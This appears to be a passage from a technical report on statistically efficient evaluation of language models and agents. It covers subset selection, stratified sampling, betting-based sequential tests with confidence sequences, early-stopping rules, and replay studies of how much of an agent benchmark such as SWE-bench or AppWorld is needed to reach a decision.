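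The researchers tested this on 35 benchmarks with about 61,500 items in total. With 80 items, the average error in a model's overall score was 5.0% of that score, compared with 8.4% for random subsets. With 200 items, the errors were 5.3% and 7.9%. The researchers tuned one setting on 12 of the 18 models at a time and tested on the other six. The experiment therefore used some earlier results, although the method doesn't need them to choose items.

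Part of the advantage probably comes from spreading the items across benchmarks. The overall score gives each benchmark equal weight, but a random draw from all 61,500 items mostly picks from the largest benchmarks and misses many small ones. That would explain why the random subsets' error hardly fell between 80 and 200 items. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of random items from each benchmark. A version of facility location that ignored the boundaries between benchmarks also beat random selection, so spreading the items probably isn't the whole explanation.

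The case for choosing items by their text is weaker on single benchmarks. In Kjorvezir and colleagues' study, which left out items with similar wording, random subsets did as well or slightly better. A varied subset can also give rare topics too much influence. In the example above, geometry makes up a quarter of the benchmark but half of the chosen items. Weighting each chosen item by the number of items it represents would correct this, if items with similar wording are also similarly difficult.

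*SubLIME* (Saranathan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chooses a subset using both the text of the items and earlier results from a few models. A small neural network learns from established benchmarks how well different kinds of subsets preserve the ranking of models. Its inputs include readability scores, the variety of topics and the results of 5 to 20 models that have run every item. For a new benchmark, it predicts which of many candidate subsets will rank models best. This method needs far fewer source models than IRT usually does, but even five full runs on a 1,000-item benchmark take 5,000 model calls.

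### Using earlier results in a search

A search over prompts seems well suited to these methods, because every candidate uses the same model and many are variations on one another. If two prompts are each right on 70% of items, and only one of them is right on 15%, their scores on the items have a correlation of 0.64, which is high enough for one prompt's scores to be useful for predicting the other's.

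The difficulty is getting the source results. Running 30 prompts on all 1,000 items takes 30,000 calls, while the successive halving schedule for 50 prompts took about 5,080. Making 30,000 calls just to choose a better subset isn't worthwhile, but the results may already exist from an earlier search or from running the finalists in full.

The search aims to find a candidate better than its predecessors, so the most important predictions are for targets stronger than the sources. Suppose 50 earlier prompts have full scores averaging 66%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the best of them scores 73%. A new prompt has a true full score of 77%, which is 11 points above the mean. With 100 items and a disagreement rate of 15%, the simple regression keeps only 55% of that gap and predicts 72% on average. A developer who compares that prediction with the current best score of 73% will more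 often than not drop a prompt that is four points better. Comparing the two prompts directly on the same 100 items would put the new one ahead about 85% of the time.

As with shrinkage, this caution is justified if the new prompt comes from the same pool as the old ones, but not if it is a real breakthrough. Bowyer and colleagues found that models from other families can serve as sources, so adding stronger ones might reduce the problem.

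AIPW is safer, and with a single earlier prompt it reduces to something very simple. If the earlier prompt's mark serves as the prediction for each item, the formula becomes

new prompt's estimated full score = earlier prompt's full score + new prompt's lead on the subset

For example, if the earlier prompt scores 70% on the full benchmark and 62% on the subset, and the new one scores 66% on the subset, the new prompt's estimated full score is 74%. This is the paired comparison from earlier in the report, expressed as a full score, and it does not pull the estimate toward the old average. The developer learns nothing new about which prompt is better, because the subset scores already show the four-point lead.

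Earlier results are more useful for comparing candidates when they show where the candidates are likely to differ. Suppose the earlier prompts all passed the same 500 of 1,000 items, all failed the same 200, and had mixed results on the other 300. Running new prompts only on the mixed items could miss improvements on the rest. If a new prompt solves 60 of the 200 items that the others failed, its full score rises by six percentage points, but its score on the mixed items doesn't change. A subset fixed at the start of a search, such as LEVI's proxy set, can miss improvements in the same way.

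Stratified sampling avoids this. The developer could draw 60 items at random from the mixed group and 20 each from the always-passed and always-failed groups, then weight each group's score by its size. If a new prompt gets 98% of the always-passed items right, 60% of the mixed ones and 10% of the always-failed ones, its full score is 69%. The standard error of the 100-item estimate is 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for simple random sampling, which would need about 270 items to match it, ignoring the finite-population correction.

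The improvement is smaller when comparing two new prompts. If they disagree on 2% of the always-passed items, 35% of the mixed ones and 12% of the always-failed ones, the standard error of the difference between their scores falls from 3.7 points to 3.2. The estimate remains unbiased however good the new prompts are, because every item still has a known chance of being in the subset. But with only 20 items from the always-failed group, the estimate of how much a prompt gains by solving a few of them is noisy. As the search finds better prompts, the developer should therefore sort the items again using the latest full runs and give more of the subset to those that have become uncertain.

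## Rules for stopping an evaluation early

The closer two candidates are, the more items it takes to separate them. If two prompts disagree on 20% of items, the earlier formula for paired comparisons gives about 150 shared items for a 10-point gap, 620 for a 5-point gap and 3,900 for a 2-point gap, at the usual standard (5% false alarms, 80% of real differences detected). Kotawala's 40 pairings of small open models show the same pattern on real benchmarks. The six pairs more than 15 points apart typically needed about 3% of the benchmark, while all seven pairs within 2 points of each other needed more items than the benchmark contained.

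Any fixed number of items is therefore too many for some pairs of candidates and too few for others. Since the developer doesn't know the gap between two candidates in advance, they can check the results after every batch and stop once one is clearly ahead, but an ordinary significance test is the wrong way to decide when to stop.

### Checking after every batch

Suppose a developer compares two equally good prompts, testing for a difference at the 5% level after each batch and stopping at the first significant result. Each test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant difference, so the overall probability of wrongly finding one prompt better rises above 5%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the classic figures for this increase in medical trials, where researchers have the same reasons to check results early.

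| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Each additional look raises the chance of a false positive by less than 5 percentage points because successive looks share most of their data. But the chance approaches 100% as the looks continue, so a developer who keeps adding items and checking will eventually find a "significant" difference between any two prompts that perform equally well.

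Pocock's remedy is to test at a stricter significance level at every look, 1.58% for five planned looks or 1.06% for ten, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, the last of five analyses had a p-value of about 4%, which would be significant in a single test but misses the 1.58% level. The drawback is that researchers have to fix the number of looks before they start.

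The problem of false findings from repeated checks is worse when a developer watches a whole leaderboard. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items and checked their ranking 200 times, using standard tests corrected for the number of pairs. At least one false statement about the ranking appeared in 30% of runs with the exact test and 51% with the normal approximation. When they checked only once, as planned in advance, both rates were below 4%.

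As with selection bias, wrongly concluding that one of two equally good prompts is better does harm only if the developer reports the difference as progress or replaces a working system for no benefit. Checking the results repeatedly also makes the developer more likely to stop while the slightly worse of two prompts happens to be ahead.

### A test that allows a check after every item

Khosravi and Huo's method controls the error rate however often the developer looks. For two candidates, A and B, it works like a pair of betting accounts:

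1. Put the items in random order. Choose an error rate, here 5%, and a maximum number of items.
2. Open two imaginary accounts with one unit each. One bets on A and the other on B.
3. Run both candidates on the next item. If only A is right, multiply A's account by 1 + λ and B's by 1 − λ, where λ is the share of the account at stake. If only B is right, do the reverse. If both are right or both are wrong, leave the accounts alone.
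4. If A's account reaches 40, stop and declare A better. If B's account reaches 40, declare B better.
5. If neither account has reached 40 when the items run out, leave the comparison unresolved.

To see why this is valid, suppose A is no better than B. A wins at most half of the disagreements on average. With λ = 0.25, a win turns one unit into 1.25 and a loss turns it into 0.75, so the account doesn't grow on average, no matter when the developer stops. If it had more than a 1-in-40 chance of ever reaching 40, a bettor who stopped there would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in such a game. By this limit, known as *Ville's inequality*, each account has at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the two together have at most 5%.

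After A has won b disagreements and lost c, an account that started with one unit and staked a fraction λ of its balance each time holds (1 + λ)ᵇ(1 − λ)ᶜ. The best stake depends on the unknown gap. If A wins 60% of disagreements, the account grows fastest with a stake of 20%, while a stake of 50% would lose almost everything in the long run. Khosravi and Huo avoid choosing a single stake by dividing each account equally among stakes of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%.

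The table follows two comparisons on items from a very large benchmark, with a maximum of 400 items. The developer checks every 50.

| Shared items | Only A right | Only B right | A's account | Only C right | Only D right | C's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 7 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 15 | 4 | 8.6 | 15 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 150 | 22 | 6 | 30.1 | 20 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 28 | 8 | 79.6 | 24 | 17 | 1.2 |
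| 300 | | | | 33 | 28 | 0.8 |
| 400 | | | | 43 | 39 | 0.7 |

A's account passes 40 by the check at 200 items, so the developer stops and keeps A. Neither C's account nor D's comes close to 40, so that comparison ends unresolved. With an ordinary exact test, the developer would have stopped both runs at 100 items, with p-values of 1.9% and 4.1%. In the second run, C led by 10 points at 100 items but by only one point at 400.

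The test needs fewer items when the gap is larger, and the developer doesn't have to know the gap in advance. With a disagreement rate of 20%, an account growing at its average rate reaches 40 after roughly 190 items for a 10-point gap, 800 for a 5-point gap and 5,000 for a 2-point gap.

Kotawala tested a similar method, which divides a single account among bets on both candidates and stops when the account reaches 20. In simulations, it used 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items on average as the standard calculation gives for a fixed-size test. But that calculation is set to detect 80% of real differences, and the sequential test detected 97% to 100%. A fixed-size test would need about 1.9 times as many items to detect 97% as to detect 80%, so much of the increase comes from the sequential test's greater sensitivity.

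The evidence for a difference between neighbours on a leaderboard can be strong or almost absent. In Kotawala's data for the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro, the models ranked fifth and sixth won 1,680 and 1,454 of their disagreements, a gap of 1.9 points. Betting with Khosravi and Huo's five stakes would turn one unit into about 600. The models ranked ninth and tenth won 1,227 and 1,200, which would leave about 0.2. Kotawala lists both pairs as unresolved under sequential testing, the first because a gap of that size should need about 12,400 items. That estimate is useful for planning a benchmark, but the recorded results are enough to separate the first pair, even by Kotawala's own formula.

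If the developer only wants to predict the full score, the test can also use the fact that the benchmark is finite. Suppose prompt A leads prompt B by 20 items after 200 of 1,000. If A were not better on the full benchmark, B would have to win the remaining 800 by at least 20 items, or 2.5 percentage points. A tie on an item is therefore weak evidence for A, and Khosravi and Huo's correction adds a little to A's account. The correction grows as fewer items remain.

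The developer can also choose which items to run. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses two accounts for human judgments of model answers, and lets an algorithm favor the prompts predicted to be most informative. The paper proves that the chance of returning the worse model stays below the chosen limit even if those predictions are wrong, as long as every prompt can still be selected.

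### Confidence sequences and larger groups

A developer may want to know how large the gap is as well as which candidate is ahead. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval for the gap after each item, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval offers that assurance only at a single sample size chosen in advance. To build the sequence, the developer uses the same kind of bet as before, with a separate account betting against each possible gap. The interval contains all the gaps whose accounts are still below the threshold.

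Pairing the candidates also narrows these intervals. In an example from *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), two systems have error rates of 2% and 4%, and their separate intervals would need about 16,700 examples to stop overlapping. A paired interval can show which system is better with far fewer examples if the systems agree on most inputs.

More candidates mean more chances of a false alarm. In the simplest version of Khosravi and Huo's method, the threshold for M candidates is M(M − 1)/0.05, which is 40 for two prompts and 49,000 for 50. Because the accounts grow exponentially, the number of items needed rises much more slowly than the threshold. For a 5-point gap, the typical stopping point goes from about 800 items to about 1,950. Khosravi and Huo also have stronger versions that use the links between pairs, such as the fact that if A beats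 B and B beats C, A must beat C.

The developer can drop any candidate at any time without losing the guarantee, as long as that candidate isn't brought back later. Dropping candidates saves the most when the question is narrow. Khosravi and Huo replayed the results of 395 models on MMLU, stopped evaluating each model once it was clearly inside or outside the top three, and needed 6.2% of the full evaluation. For only the 20 best models, they needed 31%, because those models' scores are closer together. None of these runs produced a wrong statement.

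The guarantee requires a list of candidates fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a search that writes new prompts as it goes. Such a search can still test each new prompt against the current one on fresh items, but every test could mistake a useless rewrite for an improvement. If the chance of that is 5% per test, 20 useless rewrites could produce one such mistake on average. The fixed cuts in successive halving don't have this problem, because they involve no claim that the survivors are significantly better.

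### Choosing when to stop

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, describe six reasons for ending a run.

| Rule | The developer stops when |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | one model is significantly better |
| Equivalence margin | the difference is within a range too small to matter |
| Precision | the interval around a model's score is narrow enough |
| Threshold crossing | the score is clearly above or below a required level |
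| Futility | a useful difference has become unlikely |
| Diminishing returns | more items hardly narrow the interval |

The equivalence rule requires more than a small observed difference. If one prompt leads by a point and the interval runs from −4 to +6, the prompts may still be several points apart. With a margin of 2 points, the developer can call them equivalent only when the whole interval lies between −2 and +2.

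Arviv and colleagues tested the rules on stored answers from 206 models on the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that read both images and text. They used six of its datasets, with about 14,400 items in total, and added items in batches of 100. They used Pocock's method to account for repeated checks.

The researchers' main result is an 80% cut in cost for an interval of ±2.5 points, or 5 points from end to end. An interval of ±3 points required about 15% of the items, ±2 about 30%, and ±1.5 about half. The full benchmark reached only about ±1.35. With the diminishing-returns rule, the researchers used 44% fewer items and lost 0.13 points of precision.

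The last items add so little partly because the leaderboard gives each dataset equal weight. Once a run has used up the small datasets, the remaining items come from the large ones and don't reduce the uncertainty from the small ones. The intervals are also calculated as if the benchmark were a sample of possible questions, so they don't shrink to zero even when every item has been run. A developer who only wants to predict the full score could stop sooner.

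An interval of ±2.5 points is enough to check that a model scores roughly as expected, but it is little help in ranking two models that are a point apart. Arviv and colleagues therefore also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When the gap was more than 2 points, the comparison usually skipped at least 60% of the items. When it was less than 1.2 points, the comparison usually needed the full benchmark. About 24% of all pairs were still unresolved at the end. With a 2-point equivalence margin, many of the closest pairs needed far fewer items.

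Arviv and colleagues found that sequential testing separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. Most of that advantage must come from running more items on the difficult pairs, since their sequential test is less sensitive than the fixed-sample test when both use the same number of items. The developer benefits by running the extra items only where they are needed. They did not correct for the number of pairs, so the 5% error rate applies to each comparison separately.

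Of the six rules, the threshold rule is the closest to an early cut-off. Arviv and colleagues dropped every model clearly below 60 points and ran the others until their intervals reached ±2. This removed 86 of the 206 models early and used 30% of the full evaluation, compared with 50% without the threshold. The rule works well when the developer knows the required score. In a search for the best prompt, the required score is the current best prompt's score, which is uncertain.

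### Using earlier models' results while stopping early

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines early stopping with the prediction methods of the previous section. The method uses earlier models' marks to predict how a new model will do on each item, chooses items using those predictions, and maintains a confidence sequence for the model's score on the full benchmark. The sequence remains valid when the predictions are wrong, but it narrows more slowly.

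After each item, their betting method estimates the full score as

average prediction + (mark − prediction)/(N × q)

where N is the number of items and q is the probability of choosing that item. If all items are equally likely, N × q is 1 and the correction can't exceed one mark. If an item is ten times less likely than that, its correction counts ten times as much. One surprising answer could then wipe out the account, so the bettor has to stake less on every item. When testing a full score of 70%, the largest safe stake falls from about 0.59 to 0.09.

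This helps to explain why selecting items by a rule often gained little over drawing them at random. In simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was always best, and random selection was competitive in every setting with the betting method. Progress was slower when the new model differed more from the earlier ones. Hsu and Shekhar describe the work as preliminary, and all the tests use synthetic data. Still, their results suggest that a developer who wants to stop early should start with random items and add a selection rule only if it has reduced the number of items needed for similar models.

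### How much of an agent benchmark is enough?

Huang's replay study measured how often a partial run of an agent benchmark leads to the same decision as the full run. It used public results for 24 agents on SWE-bench Lite, 13 on SWE-bench Verified, 18 on AppWorld and four on tau-bench. For each ordered pair of agents, Huang tested whether the first beats the second by more than a threshold of 0, 5 or 10 points on the tasks both had run. Huang revealed the tasks in hundreds of different orders and checked what a developer would have concluded after 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of them.

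The run had to meet the coverage rule described earlier before it could support any conclusion. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026), a follow-up study, gives an example with 100 tasks in groups of 50, 30 and 20. After 20 tasks, the run must include at least 10 from the first group, 6 from the second and 4 from the third.

Huang then resampled the observed differences between the two agents 200 times (500 for tau-bench). If A's lead was above the threshold and at most 5% of the resamples put it at or below the threshold, Huang concluded that A is better by the required amount. If the lead was at or below the threshold and at most 5% of the resamples put it above, Huang concluded that A is not better by that amount. All other cases stayed unresolved.

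A share of the tasks counted as sufficient if it met four limits:

- Among comparisons that A fails on the full benchmark, at most 5% wrongly favored A.
- Among comparisons that A passes, at most 5% wrongly went against A.
- At most 5% of all cases reached a conclusion without covering the groups.
- At most 25% of all cases stayed unresolved.

| Benchmark | Threshold 0 | Threshold 5 points | Threshold 10 points |
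|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | not by 95% | 55% | 35% |

Fifteen percent of AppWorld is about 88 tasks, and 90% of SWE-bench Verified is about 446. Benchmark size clearly doesn't explain the differences.

Comparisons on SWE-bench Lite become easier with a higher threshold because many of its agents have similar scores. It is easy to show that neither of two nearly equal agents beats the other by 10 points, even though they are hard to rank. With a threshold of zero, 154 of the 552 comparisons have a true gap within 5 points of the threshold, compared with 121 at a threshold of 5.

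The decision rule also contributes to the failure at 95%. Suppose A leads by 10 tasks after 285 of 300, and the agents have disagreed on 57. A will be tied or behind in about a tenth of the resamples, so the comparison stays unresolved. But to catch up, B would have to solve at least 10 more of the last 15 tasks than A, which is very unlikely when the agents disagree on one task in five. Resampling doesn't account for how few tasks are left, but Khosravi and Huo's correction for a finite benchmark does.

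On SWE-bench Verified, the coverage rule is probably the main obstacle. The agents are more than 10 points apart in 54 of the 78 pairs, and a quarter of the tasks should be enough to separate most of those. Yet with a quarter of the tasks, 93.6% of comparisons were still unresolved, and raising the threshold did not change the share of tasks needed. Huang found that the unresolved rate came within the limit between 75% and 90% of the tasks, as coverage of the repositories improved. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough at a threshold of zero when each group was allowed to be one task short.

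### Low error from easy pairs

At 25% of the tasks, SWE-bench Verified already met both 5% error limits, but this is weak evidence that the rule is reliable because only 6.4% of the comparisons had reached a conclusion. Huang counts an unresolved comparison as neither right nor wrong but keeps it in the total, so a rule that never reached a conclusion would have no errors. Even if the developer had tossed a coin for the 6.4%, only about 3% of all comparisons would have been wrong.

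The limit on unresolved comparisons prevents this. An error rate calculated only from the decided pairs would be high for the coin toss, but it would still be low for a rule that decided only the pairs 20 points apart. A developer therefore needs to know both how often the rule is wrong and how many pairs it leaves unresolved.

Leaving some pairs undecided reduces the number of tasks needed. On AppWorld, a version of the rule that had to decide every pair needed 50% of the tasks to meet the error limits, compared with 15% for the main version. The share of tasks needed also depends on how cautious the rule is. Allowing 10% of the resamples to disagree instead of 5% lowered AppWorld's share to 10%, while allowing only 2% raised it to 25%.

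These error rates apply to a single decision at a budget chosen in advance. A developer who applied the same rule after every 5% of the tasks and stopped at the first conclusion would make more errors than the replay shows. In Huang and Shen's version, the developer always uses the full planned budget before promoting the new agent, rejecting it or abstaining.

Huang and Shen's study also adds two benchmarks. OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, needed no more than 25% of its tasks at a threshold of zero. On Terminal-Bench, they limited the running time instead of the number of tasks, and too many comparisons were still unresolved after 95% of the running time.

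### Running the cheapest tasks first

In Huang's test on tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks covered the domains unevenly and missed most of the differences larger than 5 points, including both of those larger than 10.

Another problem is that the order of the tasks can depend on the agent. Huang sorted the tasks by what the tested agent had spent on each, and an agent may spend little on a task because it solved it quickly or because it gave up. Sorting this way therefore partly selects tasks by the behavior the benchmark is supposed to measure. It also requires costs that are unknown until the agent has run the tasks.

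A developer can save money without this bias by using earlier agents' costs to sort tasks into cheap and expensive groups, then drawing at random from both. The developer can draw a smaller share of the expensive group if each task drawn from it gets more weight in the score, as in stratified sampling. If 200 cheap tasks cost $1 each and 100 expensive ones cost $10 each, running half of the cheap tasks and a fifth of the expensive ones costs $300 instead of $1,200, and every task still has a known chance of selection.

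### What a replay can't measure

A replay can measure errors exactly because the full result is already known. But it reuses the same recorded answers, so it leaves out the variation between runs of the same agent. It also can't show whether the agent that scores higher on the benchmark would do better on new tasks. If two agents are one task apart out of 300, the replay ranks one above the other, but that gap is almost no help in predicting which would do better on another task. The zero-threshold results for SWE-bench Lite partly measure how hard it is to reproduce such small differences.

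The results come from the public leaderboard entries that Huang used, including only four agents on tau-bench. Candidates in a search are usually closer in score, so a developer would do better to replay complete results from an earlier search, with the threshold set to the smallest improvement worth having.

### Unresolved pairs in a search

Ling and colleagues recommend leaving a comparison unresolved when the items can't distinguish between two models. In a search, the developer still has to choose whether to keep both models, run more items or pick the cheaper model.

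When the difference between two prompts is unresolved, keeping both is usually best in the early stages, where it adds few model calls. In the successive halving schedule for 50 prompts, taking one extra prompt into the third stage needs 63 more calls, while taking one into the last stage needs 500. A simple rule is to drop a prompt only when one of the remaining prompts is clearly better. The developer shouldn't treat unresolved pairs as ties, though. If three prompts score 80%, 77% and 74%, the first and second may be unresolved, and so may the second and third, even though the first is clearly better than the third.

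Running more items makes sense if a realistic number could settle the question. After 400 items, prompts C and D from the earlier example were one point apart and disagreed on about 20% of items. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 16,000 shared items by the usual standard. If the benchmark has only 1,000, finishing it would show which prompt has the higher full score, but probably not which is better on new questions.

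For C and D, the developer could instead choose on cost, speed or prompt length, but this is safe only if the largest plausible loss is acceptable. If the developer planned to check the results only once, at 400 items, an ordinary 95% interval for C's lead runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points, so D might be as much as 5 points worse. Some developers would accept that risk if D costs half as much to run. Others could run both prompts on 2,000 items, which would narrow the interval to about 2 points either side of the observed lead, and then choose the cheaper prompt if the remaining risk is small enough.

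Huang notes that a high rate of unresolved pairs may be acceptable when the developer then evaluates those pairs on the full benchmark, but not when a purchase or deployment decision must be based on the partial run alone.
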